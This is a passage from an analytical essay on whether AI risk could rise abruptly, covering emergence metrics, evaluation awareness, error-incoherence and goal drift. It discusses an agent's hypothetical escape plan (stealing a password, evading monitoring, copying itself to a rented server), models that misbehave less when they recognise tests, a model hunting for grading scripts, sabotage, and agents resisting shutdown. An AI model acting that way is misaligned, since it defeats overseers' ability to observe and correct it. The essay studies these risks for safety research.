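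The models were also not independent of each other or evenly spread in size. In the 2024 analysis, 63 per cent were fine-tuned versions and 54 per cent used the Llama architecture. A fifth had between 6.53 and 6.65 billion parameters, while only 2 per cent had between 35 and 80 billion. Sun and colleagues say none of their curves starts with a flat stretch, yet they also report that MMLU scores did not rise until about 1.3 billion parameters. That would fit the tipping point Du and colleagues found on the same exam.

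The result is good evidence that one cannot predict a sudden gain from a model's size alone, whatever its family, but weak evidence against sudden gains within a single family. Someone watching a public leaderboard would probably see smooth trends whether or not individual families had sudden gains.

### When pass or fail is the right score

Part of the dispute is about what the score is for, which more data cannot settle. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences. In an example from Berti and colleagues, a model adds 4,237 and 5,487 and answers 2,724 instead of 9,724. Token edit distance counts this as one small mistake, which may be reasonable for a researcher studying how models learn arithmetic, but someone using the answer to pay an invoice would be off by 7,000.

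For risk, the choice of score should depend on how much harm partial success does. If an agent that does half the work causes about half the harm, a pass-or-fail score creates a jump that does not exist in the harm. Suppose an agent sends fraudulent emails, and a tester counts the campaign as successful only if it reaches 1,000 victims, a cut-off as arbitrary as the one for the photographs. The score may jump when the number of victims rises from 990 to 1,010, even though the harm has hardly changed.

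If the harm requires every step to succeed, the pass-or-fail score is the right one, and a graded score is misleading. For example, to run a copy of itself outside its developer's control, an agent might have to obtain a password, avoid the monitoring, copy its files, rent a server and start the program there. If it completes only four of these five steps, no copy is running.

If the stages are independent, the figures for the five-digit sums apply here too. As the graded score rises from 60 to 80 to 95 per cent, the chance of carrying out the whole plan rises from 8 to 33 to 77 per cent. Although one could reasonably call the steeper curve an artefact in the case of the sums, here it measures the actual risk of escape.

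Many real plans fall between these two cases. An agent stopped at the fourth stage may already have stolen passwords, which is harmful in itself, and the failed attempt may alert its overseers. Another agent may be able to retry a failed stage or find a way around it. A good score would be based on the combinations of successes that lead to harm, instead of giving equal credit for every stage or credit only for completing the last.

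Even when harm is all-or-nothing, graded scores are useful for forecasting it. An agent that gets through each of a plan's five stages 40 per cent of the time completes the whole plan only about 1 per cent of the time, so 20 trial runs would show no complete success about four times in five. Testing the stages separately would reveal much more. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly suggest that graded metrics are probably better for forecasting capabilities, and that pass-or-fail metrics need a lot of test data.

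Some researchers want to settle the dispute by looking inside the models. Berti and colleagues follow Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), who argue that accuracy curves can't show whether an ability is truly emergent, because that requires evidence of a new mechanism inside the network. Such evidence matters for understanding how models learn, but an agent that has begun to complete dangerous plans is just as dangerous without a new mechanism.

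A graded score suits the block towers that Everitt and colleagues used to measure goal-directedness, but it would be a mistake to judge the risk of an all-or-nothing plan with the same kind of score. It would be just as wrong to assume that goal-directedness has tipping points because some test results do. The studies in this dispute mostly tested whether models could do sums, recall facts or answer short questions, and none measured goal-directedness or harmful conduct. A model's willingness to keep pursuing a goal may develop quite differently from its ability to add.

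Researchers could test whether sudden gains are real or made by the metric by training the same agent from many seeds, giving each version long tasks, and recording both how many stages it completes and how often it finishes. Zhao and colleagues used small networks and partial resets because training many large models from scratch is too expensive. Training many agents would be too expensive for the same reason, and the long tasks would add to the cost.

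## When danger needs goal-directedness and situational awareness together

A dangerous project may require an agent to have several abilities at once, as well as to complete every stage. If an agent holds to an unwanted goal but does not know that people check its work, it will probably pursue the goal in plain view, where they can stop it. An agent with no lasting aim of its own has nothing to hide, even if it knows exactly when people are checking.

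*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* includes this combination in its definition of the systems to worry about, which have advanced capabilities, make plans in pursuit of goals, and have what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. Carlsmith adds that this awareness comes in degrees. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* lists situational awareness, misaligned goals and power-seeking as separate conditions, so a system can meet one without the others.

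### Multiplying the abilities

Let g be the probability that an agent keeps to its goal throughout a long project, a the probability that it understands its situation well enough not to give itself away, and c the probability that it has the skills the project needs. If the project needs all three, and the three are independent, then

joint capacity = g × a × c

| Each ability | Average | Joint capacity |
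|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.343 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |

The average rises in a straight line, while more than half of the rise in joint capacity comes after the abilities pass 0.7. Joint capacity still rises fairly gradually, going from 10 to 90 per cent as the abilities go from 0.46 to 0.97. Success on a 1,000-step task, by contrast, goes from 10 to 90 per cent when step accuracy improves by about a fifth of a percentage point. A developer whose models reached 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 would have reasonable warning, because they would see joint capacities of 13, 22 and 34 per cent.

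The rise can be much more abrupt if the abilities arrive at different times. With abilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, the average is 0.6 and the joint capacity, which is their product, is zero. If the third ability reaches 0.9 in the next model, the average rises to 0.9 and the product to 0.73. The danger begins only when the last ability appears, and it grows slowly if that ability does, because the product is then 0.81 times that ability.

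An average over these three abilities would at least change when the last one appeared. A goal-directedness score measures only g, and only for the goal in the prompt, so awareness could rise from 0 to 0.9 without changing the score.

In a small experiment reported in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained image generators on pictures of shapes with four of the eight possible combinations of form, colour and size. During training, the generators suddenly became able to draw combinations they had not seen. The researchers attribute this sudden improvement to a multiplicative effect, since a picture of a small blue triangle is right only if its size, colour and form are all right. They also scored each picture by multiplying three probabilities, so their metric was bound to produce some of the effect. They warn against applying the result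 directly to large models.

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) predicts that models become good at combining skills later than at using single skills, but not in a sudden jump. Once a model is reasonably good at single skills, it has to be scaled up tenfold to become as good at pairs of skills, and tenfold again for groups of four. If dangerous combinations followed this pattern, they would appear late, but after a predictable amount of scaling. However, the theory concerns skills that a model applies to a piece of text, and a lasting goal may not be a skill of that kind.

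### When the abilities are not independent

Suppose each of the three conditions holds half the time. If they are independent, all three hold together 12.5 per cent of the time. If they always hold on the same occasions, that figure is 50 per cent. The proportional difference is largest when each condition rarely holds. If each holds 10 per cent of the time, perfect correlation raises the joint figure from 0.1 to 10 per cent, a hundredfold increase. If each holds 90 per cent of the time, the joint figure rises only from 73 to 90 per cent.

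With perfect correlation, the joint capacity therefore equals the average, and the bend in the curve disappears. Early on, the danger would then be easier to see, but also greater than the product suggests. Conditions can also interfere with each other, so three that each hold half the time may never all hold at once. This could happen if an agent that thinks hard about its situation tends to lose track of its goal. Correlation can't make up for a missing ability, because the joint capacity can never exceed the smallest of the three.

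Separately, abilities may be correlated across models. If one general trait drives all three, they will rise together roughly as in the table, but if they depend on separate training choices, one may lag far behind and then catch up within a single model generation.

The product also assumes that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, relaxes this with the generalised mean, which has an exponent p for how far abilities can substitute for each other:

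M = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of the n scores. As p goes to negative infinity, it approaches the lowest score. For ability scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, it gives 0.6 when p is 1, 0.4 when p is 0.5, and 0 when p is 0.

Fourati applied the formula to published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 in ten areas of cognition. GPT-4 averaged 27 per cent and GPT-5 averaged 58 per cent, but their geometric means were 0 and 16 per cent. GPT-5 scored zero at storing long-term memories, and its geometric mean is above zero only because Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. Raising that score from 0 to 30 per cent would add three points to the average and more than triple the geometric mean.

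The choice of p for a dangerous project depends on what could substitute for a missing ability. An agent needs little situational awareness if hardly anyone is checking. It may not need a particular skill if it can get a tool or a person to do the work. Oversight can make a helpful ability necessary, so a model that is dangerous under loose checks could be harmless under close ones. The reverse could also be true if the model had learned to get past the close checks.

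### Three ways to measure awareness

To use the product, researchers would need a value for a. Most of their work has been on evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, which is one part of situational awareness. They usually start with the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024. One part of it contains 400 prompts, half typical of tests and half typical of ordinary use, such as a request for a lecture on a project-planning method.

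The simplest way to check whether a model can tell testing from deployment is to ask it which kind of prompt it has received. Researchers can also train a probe to find the distinction in the model's internal activations. They give the model pairs of prompts, one about being tested and one about being deployed, and take the difference between its average activations on the two kinds. That difference is a direction, and they measure how far a new prompt's activations lie along it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* did this with Llama-3.3-70B. The probes also correctly classified existing safety tests as tests, so those tests may already look artificial to models.

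Studies usually report results as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a more test-like score than a randomly chosen deployment prompt. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The remaining approach is to check the model's written reasoning for remarks that it may be in a test, which are known as verbalised evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared this approach with probes in six open models. Every model had a layer where the probe reached an AUROC above 0.7, yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness. Prompts that the probe scored as most test-like were hardly more likely to produce such remarks. The correlation between probe scores and remarks stayed below 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction predicted the remarks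 at least as well as the probe did.

The measured rate of verbalised awareness depends on how responses are scored. Heidari and colleagues used another language model to judge responses from the fine-tuned Olmo 3 models. On a scale from 0 to 3, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt, the judge found signs of awareness in about 3 to 6 per cent of responses. On a scale from 0 to 100, it gave 57 to 67 per cent of the same responses a score above zero. Percentages from different studies are therefore hardly comparable.

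*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of disagreement more widely. It compared six measures across up to 37 open models, and only one of the fifteen pairs of measures was significantly correlated. So there is no single agreed value of a, and each measure could give a different answer about whether awareness has arrived.

### Whether awareness grows smoothly with size

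*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that evaluation awareness scales predictably with model size. The researchers probed 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and used the best layer of each. They found that the distance of its AUROC from 0.5 followed a power law in model size, and concluded that one could forecast the evaluation awareness of larger models.

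This trend calls for caution because three of the four families came in only one or two sizes, so most of it compares different families. The researchers left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, partly because earlier work suggested they had seen test material in training. GPT-OSS-20B gave a much weaker signal when the researchers changed its chat template. A power law also can't continue for long, because the AUROC can never differ from 0.5 by more than 0.5.

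Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same 400 prompts but more sizes per family. Across six sizes of Qwen 2.5, the best AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.79 at 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion, and rose to 0.75 at 14 billion. In Gemma 2 it fell steadily, from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion. Gemma's accuracy when asked directly also fell, from 77 per cent for the smallest model to 51 per cent for the largest. Manek checked whether Qwen had memorised the test and found no sign of it.

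The two papers do not directly contradict each other, since the power law was based on Gemma 3, not Gemma 2. But together they suggest that a smooth trend across families can hide quite irregular trends within them, as averages can. Manek also found that in Qwen and Gemma the clearest signal moved from late layers in the small models towards earlier ones in the largest. Similarly, *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) finds that among models below 14 billion parameters, larger ones rely less on a prompt's format and more on its context. So a score can stay level while the underlying ability changes.

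In a different test, Nayan and colleagues had models sort 500 chat transcripts into tests and real use. AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in model size. Training a model of a given size to follow instructions added 0.05 to 0.17. The best model reached 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people. Many models seemed to recognise the format of test questions. When they separated format from purpose, so that some real requests looked like exam questions, Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.68 to 0.51, which is no better than guessing.

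### The jump during reinforcement learning

Training may be a better guide than size. In a September 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, the rate of verbalised awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent between an early and a late version of the same experimental OpenAI model. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn (2025) says the model was going through a long run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. He says that by the end it often reasoned about what the grader wanted and regularly searched its files for the grading script.

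Since it was one model, size can't explain the tenfold rise. But two measurements can't show whether the rate rose steadily or suddenly, and a developer with only these two versions would see a jump either way. Hobbhahn doubts that a quirk of one company's training caused the rise. In a separate, short training run, the researchers removed every example that mentioned being tested, and awareness still went up.

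A forum post, *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, gives a more detailed series of measurements. OLMo 3 is an open model whose developers released versions from throughout its training. The post uses 444 harmful or adversarial prompts, with eight responses to each. At the end of the model's initial training on text, about 1.2 per cent of its reasoning mentioned a possible test. The rate rose when the model learned to imitate example responses, dropped sharply when it trained on pairs of better and worse responses, and rose again during reinforcement learning. Over ten versions from that last stage, the rate rose by about half on average, with small fluctuations but no single large jump.

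In the imitation stage, the model was copying what it saw, since 21 per cent of the example responses to a sample of safety prompts mentioned a possible test. The drop is harder to explain. The better responses in the pairs mentioned tests more often than the worse ones (8 against 1.6 per cent), and a commenter points out that this should have pushed the rate up.

This means that *a*, the situational awareness term in the product, can differ a lot between two models of the same size with similar average goal-directedness scores. The change need not be sudden, and anyone who measures *a* regularly during training has a good chance of seeing it change.

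### What recognition does to the scores

Goal-directedness and situational awareness can also interact through the measurements themselves. Let r be the share of test runs in which a model recognises that it is in a test. Then

measured score = (1 − r) × score when unaware + r × score when aware

In a hypothetical example, a test measures how often three successive models misbehave. The first never recognises the test and misbehaves in 10 per cent of runs. The second recognises the test in 40 per cent of runs, and misbehaves in 1 per cent of those and 16 per cent of the rest. The third recognises it in 70 per cent of runs, and misbehaves in 1 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the rest. The measured rates are 10, 10 and 9.7 per cent. If the models behave in real use as they do when unaware of the test, misconduct has tripled while the measured rate has barely changed.

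The series looks smooth because what the scores measure changes from model to model. At first they almost entirely reflect ordinary behaviour, but by the third model they mostly reflect how the model behaves when it recognises a test. Averaging over more tasks would not fix this if the model recognised those as tests too.

A goal-directedness score could also err in the opposite direction, by overstating how much more persistent models have become. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when Everitt and colleagues encouraged it. If recognising a test has the same effect as encouragement, part of any rise in the score might come from better recognition rather than greater persistence in real use. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happens.

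### How much conduct changes

The strongest evidence that awareness changes behavior comes from experiments that alter awareness. Hobbhahn reports that covert misconduct rose when researchers removed remarks about testing from a model's reasoning and fell when they inserted such remarks, though neither change was complete. Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, although Hobbhahn thinks questions about causation remain.

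Just telling a model that it is being tested can change its behavior. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation, and bias fell in almost every model. Most of the models showed little awareness of being tested without the note, so their ordinary scores were probably not badly distorted.

Observational results support the same conclusion but are easier to misread. According to the OLMo post, a study by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that refusals of harmful requests were 3 to 18 percentage points more common among responses that mentioned a test. Such responses made up about 3 to 6 per cent of the total, so even if the remarks caused the whole difference, they would have raised the average refusal rate by at most about one point. If the share were 20.6 per cent, as it was for OpenAI's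 experimental model, an 18-point difference would raise the average by almost four points.

The remarks may not cause the whole difference, because blatantly harmful prompts tend to produce both refusals and suspicion. When the OLMo post compared responses to the same prompt to account for this, the effect on refusals varied widely between versions of the model and perhaps grew somewhat during reinforcement learning. Heidari and colleagues also cite Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), who inserted statements of awareness into the reasoning of open models and found that these had limited effect on behaviour.

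Nayan and colleagues sent harmful requests to 35 open models, which complied 18 per cent of the time on average. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered compliance to 13.2 per cent, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2 per cent. The models may have been reacting to anything that raised the stakes, rather than specifically to being watched. In the study's one strong correlation, the models that were best at spotting tests changed their answers least when the framing changed, contrary to the simplest version of the worry.

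These findings conflict less than they seem to. Most of the weak effects come from open models and requests for harmful information, while the clearest effects come from leading companies' models in tests of covert misconduct. We would expect roughly this pattern if situational awareness matters more as models become more capable, but the tests differ in so many ways that it could easily have another cause.

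A model that never mentions being tested may still have recognised the test. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, a single-author analysis of 32,170 responses, found that six models refused 7.5 to 13 points more often on prompts labelled as tests than on those labelled as real use. Cues in the prompt predicted refusals better than anything the models wrote about being tested. The two sets of prompts may have differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive. Heidari and colleagues describe a more direct case, in which fine-tuning models on documents about how evaluations work made them score as safer, although they never mentioned a test.

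One response is to build tests that models can't recognise. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed models as research assistants at an AI company, in a simulation that none of them could reliably distinguish from real deployment. Building such tests is slow, and realism alone may not be enough. Hobbhahn recalls an OpenAI model that did not believe in the successor system described in a test because it was convinced that the next model had to be GPT-5. His team had to rewrite the scenario to fit the model's mistaken beliefs.

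## Whether longer tasks make agents more or less coherent

An agent that hides a project from its overseers has to pursue the same goal throughout. If agents become less consistent as their tasks get longer, long-term pursuit of an unwanted goal may be further off than rising scores suggest. The best evidence that they do comes from a research fellowship programme at Anthropic. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues investigated whether AI systems fail by repeating the same mistake or by making different ones each time.

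### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Suppose researchers give a model the same question 30 times. Statisticians call error that repeats itself bias, and error that changes from run to run variance. The two add up:

error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes in every run, while a score of 1 means its answers are right on average and all the error comes from variation between runs.

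On coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues record which automated tests the agent's code passes. If it passes a test in a share p of runs, their formula gives an error of 1 − p, a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). Error-incoherence on that test is then simply p, so an agent that gets better at passing the test automatically becomes more "incoherent". Here is a hypothetical example:

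| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that pass | 50% | 95% |
| Error | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Squared bias | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| Variance | 0.25 | 0.0475 |
| Error-incoherence | 50% | 95% |

The error falls tenfold and the variance falls to about a fifth, so the newer model behaves much more consistently. Its error-incoherence nearly doubles only because the squared bias falls a hundredfold. Error-incoherence can also rise when a model becomes less consistent, as when its pass rate goes from 10 to 50 per cent and the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.25.

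With many tests, the researchers divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. The result is, in effect, the chance that an agent that has just failed a test would pass it in another run. An agent that always passes the same half of its tests has an error-incoherence of 0. An agent that passes each test half the time has the same average pass rate, but its error-incoherence is 50 per cent.

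### What the study found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, generally with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks were difficult science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every sample, though the researchers chose this example for its unusually high variance.

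When the researchers sorted questions by how long the models reasoned, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions the agent took. The multiple-choice safety questions are weaker evidence than the rest, because the researchers show only the question sets with a noticeable trend.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence. The same was true of SWE-bench runs with more actions than usual.

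Telling a model to reason for longer, by contrast, improved performance and slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that a larger reasoning budget helps models backtrack and correct their errors.

Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their error-incoherence was lower on the easy questions but level or higher on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3's error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

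The researchers also trained networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks ended up closer to that point, and their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps. But the networks always produced their most likely output, so the variance here comes from 4,096 different starting points, not from repeated attempts at the same problem.

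Hägele and colleagues take all this as some evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They make an exception for cases where developers reward the wrong thing, since more capable models will then achieve that wrong goal more reliably, and bias could come to dominate the error.

### Criticisms and replies

In the best-known criticism, a forum post titled *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a user called RobertM objects that the technical meaning of incoherence is far from the ordinary one. Under the technical definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent, while a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is highly incoherent, even though it is hardly ever wrong. RobertM sees no reason to trust that the second model won't work against people.

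Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, accepts the point about the broken model but thinks people would be much better off with the nearly perfect one. He argues that if it pursued an unwanted goal, it would not pursue the same one in every copy or over time. This claim seems too strong, because the study did not measure whether a model keeps to one goal within a run. An agent could pick a different unwanted goal each time it starts and then stick to it for a week. Its errors would vary from run to run, so they would count as incoherent under the study's measure.

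Another author acknowledged something close to this in a reply to RobertM. He suggested calling the measure "cross-sample error-consistency". He distinguished it from how few errors a model makes and from whether its errors within one transcript are related. He also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. The researchers then revised the paper and its blog post, which now use the term "error-incoherence".

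RobertM also thinks the paper oversells its results on model size, since coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most experiments. Sohl-Dickstein replies that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that more intelligent systems were more incoherent in two of the three main settings. But one of those two is the artificial optimiser, and the other is a survey in which five people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. The third setting, which used actual language models, gave the mixed results. Both sides accept that incoherence rises with task length but disagree about what this means.

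A commenter on RobertM's post finds even the result on length unsurprising, because both people and machines make more mistakes on harder tasks. Comparing attempts at the same question partly answers this objection. But *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. If so, longer attempts would vary more because of the questions, whatever model was answering, and the experiment doesn't rule this out.

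A more serious problem with using the study to judge risk is that bias can come from ignorance. A model that has never learned a certain fact may get the same question wrong 30 times without pursuing any unwanted goal. RobertM makes this point about the small networks in the artificial optimiser, which had high bias because they lacked ability. Sohl-Dickstein doubts that the distinction is clear, since a lack of ability can also cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. But the distinction matters a great deal for the threshold argument, because as models learn more, bias due to ignorance will shrink and error-incoherence may rise, even if no model has become less likely to pursue an unwanted goal.

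### What the ratio could hide

Error-incoherence is also an aggregate score, so it can hide a few consistent failures. Suppose an agent attempts 500 tasks, each with a single pass-or-fail test, and passes each of them 80 per cent of the time. Its total error is 100 and its variance is 80, so its error-incoherence is 80 per cent. If it instead always sabotages five of these tasks, the total error rises to 104, the variance falls to 79.2, and error-incoherence falls only to 76 per cent. Anyone who checked each task separately would see five with no successes, but would still have to find out whether the agent was unable or unwilling to do them.

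Consistent misconduct can also look like variance within a single task. If an agent sabotages its work whenever a certain file is missing, and this happens in 5 per cent of runs, the agent passes the other 95 per cent. Its error-incoherence is 95 per cent, although it follows the same rule every time. Someone who knew about the file could see the pattern by separating the runs with the file from those without it.

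A commenter on RobertM's post notes that in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is to choose moves at random, so an expert player's results will vary even though its goal stays the same.

Sohl-Dickstein argues that a schemer of the kind Carlsmith describes fits into the framework as an extreme case of bias, because it consistently brings about an outcome that people don't want. That would be true if researchers could measure the outcome it was working towards. But if the schemer behaves well whenever they test it, they will see only its unintentional mistakes, which may well be inconsistent.

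*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the aggregate covers at least three kinds of failure with different causes and fixes. A fix for one kind could change the total quickly, which matters for forecasting. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging E answers to a question divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged. Suppose a system has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.04, so its error-incoherence is 80 per cent. If it averaged 16 answers, its variance would fall to 0.0025 and its error-incoherence to 20 per cent, with no change to the underlying model.

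The researchers expect other kinds of error correction to have a similar effect. They also note that averaging is impractical for an agent whose actions can't be undone. Still, the inconsistency of present agents is a weak reason to expect later ones to be inconsistent, especially since recovering from mistakes already helps agents complete longer tasks.

### Goal drift in long runs

Comparing separate runs does not show whether an agent keeps to its goal within a single run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, using the stock-trading simulation mentioned earlier. The agent manages a portfolio for an invented company, with a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the firms it invests in. Each step represents three months. The researchers ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with 20 random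 seeds per setting.

In some runs, the agent received emails and news articles that pushed it towards a competing goal, though none contained an explicit instruction to switch. The drift score is how much this pressure reduced the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its own goal. A fall from 80 per cent to 60 per cent, for example, gives a score of 0.2. Agents told to maximise profits scored 0.51 to 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored 0.25 to 0.37. Drift fell significantly when the instructions told the agent to pursue its goal and ignore the other one.

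In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profits for 2 to 64 steps, supposedly to help it reduce emissions later, then recognise that this phase was over and return to its original goal. Even with the stronger instructions, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its new investments in 240 runs. But after 64 steps (about 90,000 tokens) and with added pressure, it often failed to sell the polluting stocks it had already bought, scoring 0.72 for this kind of drift.

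To find the cause, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long message that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared, so text length was not the main cause. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its own replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. They see this as suggestive evidence that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant. When they deleted the history but kept the portfolio, drift no longer increased with the length of the earlier phase.

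An agent that keeps its polluting stocks in every run makes the same mistake each time, which would count as bias rather than the inconsistency that Hägele and colleagues measured. The averages alone do not show how consistent the agents were, since a score of 0.72 could mean that every run drifted by about that much or that 72 per cent of runs drifted completely.

If copying does cause drift, a long record could keep an agent pursuing an unwanted goal as well as pull it away from an assigned one. An agent that had spent a day pursuing the wrong goal might continue because its record was full of examples of doing so. *Inherited Goal Drift* lends this some support, since newer models often copied the drift in a weaker agent's record, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. How well a model put higher-priority instructions ahead of lower-priority ones did not reliably predict whether it would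 drift. But people introduced the competing goal in all these experiments, so the results don't show that agents develop unwanted goals by themselves.

### Why long tasks may require something like wanting

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects agents to become more persistent as they get better at long tasks, because he thinks persistence and the ability to do long tasks are more or less the same thing. A large engineering project runs into obstacles that nobody foresaw. An agent that switched targets at every obstacle would rarely finish, so one that does finish must keep finding ways back to the same target. Such an agent behaves as though it wants something, though Soares makes no claim about whether it feels anything like desire.

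He adds that the target need not be the one the developers intended. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, but humans came to want things like good meals and admiring friends, and later invented birth control. An AI system might similarly acquire a mix of goals that led to good results in training but diverged from the intended goal afterwards. If people then tried to shut it down, it might treat them as another obstacle.

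His argument for persistence is more convincing than his argument about the target, for which he admits he offers even less support. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fit the claim about persistence, since it was both the most reliable agent in the trading simulation and the best at returning to its goal after a long detour. But people had given it that goal, and an agent could be extremely persistent in pursuing the goals it is given without having any lasting goal of its own.

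Soares also describes wanting as a matter of degree. A chess program already has a narrow form of it, because it steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent does. His argument suggests that goal-directed behaviour will increase as agents complete longer tasks, but it gives no reason to expect a sudden change. Any steep rise in risk would have to come from something else, such as small gains compounding over many steps.

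*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives a different reason to expect agents to become more consistent. In one example, an assistant agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes at $7, then saves $1 by giving up everything except evening visits. It is paying $6 for less than it could have had for $5. If the assistant would rather not waste money, it has a reason to resolve its conflicting preferences. Its makers have a similar reason to fix it, and less wasteful competitors may replace it.

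Grace is replying to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who argued that we can't predict how an AI will behave from such considerations, because any behaviour is the best way to satisfy some possible preference. A robot twitching on the ground, for example, could be satisfying a preference for exactly those twitches. Grace agrees that this is logically possible but thinks it unlikely. A system that starts out with ordinary preferences, such as for money or points, will probably end up with more consistent versions of them. Because it no longer works against itself, it will probably also be more goal-directed.

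She does not conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong this pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become consistent and still aren't. Sohl-Dickstein doubts that developers are applying much of this pressure, since they train models to make fewer errors overall, whatever the mix of bias and variance. But fewer errors overall usually means less inconsistency in absolute terms, as with the older and newer models. An agent can therefore become more dependable without anyone training specifically for coherence.

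### Predictions for tasks that last days

Hägele and colleagues stopped each SWE-bench run after 250 messages or one hour, and they tested models from 2025. Extrapolating their results to tasks that take days is speculative, particularly now that recent agents can reportedly finish work that takes a person a week. Still, the results suggest that if 30 copies of an agent attempted the same five-day project and six did something they shouldn't, those six would do mostly unrelated things. One might delete the wrong files while another abandons the project.

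On Soares's view, agents that can reliably complete the project should also be good at getting around obstacles. If they have acquired an unwanted goal, the six copies might use different methods but would tend towards the same result, such as gaining access to more computers. If people blocked one method, the agents would look for another. Grace's argument supports a weaker prediction, without a timescale, that later versions will waste less effort on conflicting aims.

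The same agent could fit both views, because Hägele and colleagues are mainly describing how agents fail, while Soares is describing what they need in order to succeed. They would also agree that rewarding agents for a badly chosen goal, such as passing tests by any means, might lead all six copies to tamper with the tests. They disagree about whether highly capable agents will consistently pursue goals that nobody trained them to have.

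Running agents many times on long projects could help settle this if researchers record both whether the project succeeded and what each unauthorised action would have achieved. In a list of failed tests alone, six attempts to gain computing power by different methods could look like unrelated failures. Researchers could then block the method an agent had used and run the agent again. If it found another way to the same result, that would be evidence of a goal. If it did something unrelated, the "hot mess" explanation would be more plausible.

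## Why an agent's conduct can change suddenly under oversight

Blocking one of an agent's methods and watching whether it tries another can reveal a goal only if the agent acts while people are watching. An agent that expects people to stop it has a reason to wait. If the chance of success grows slowly from one model to the next, the agent's conduct may stay the same for several models and then change completely, without a sudden gain in any ability.

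### When acting pays

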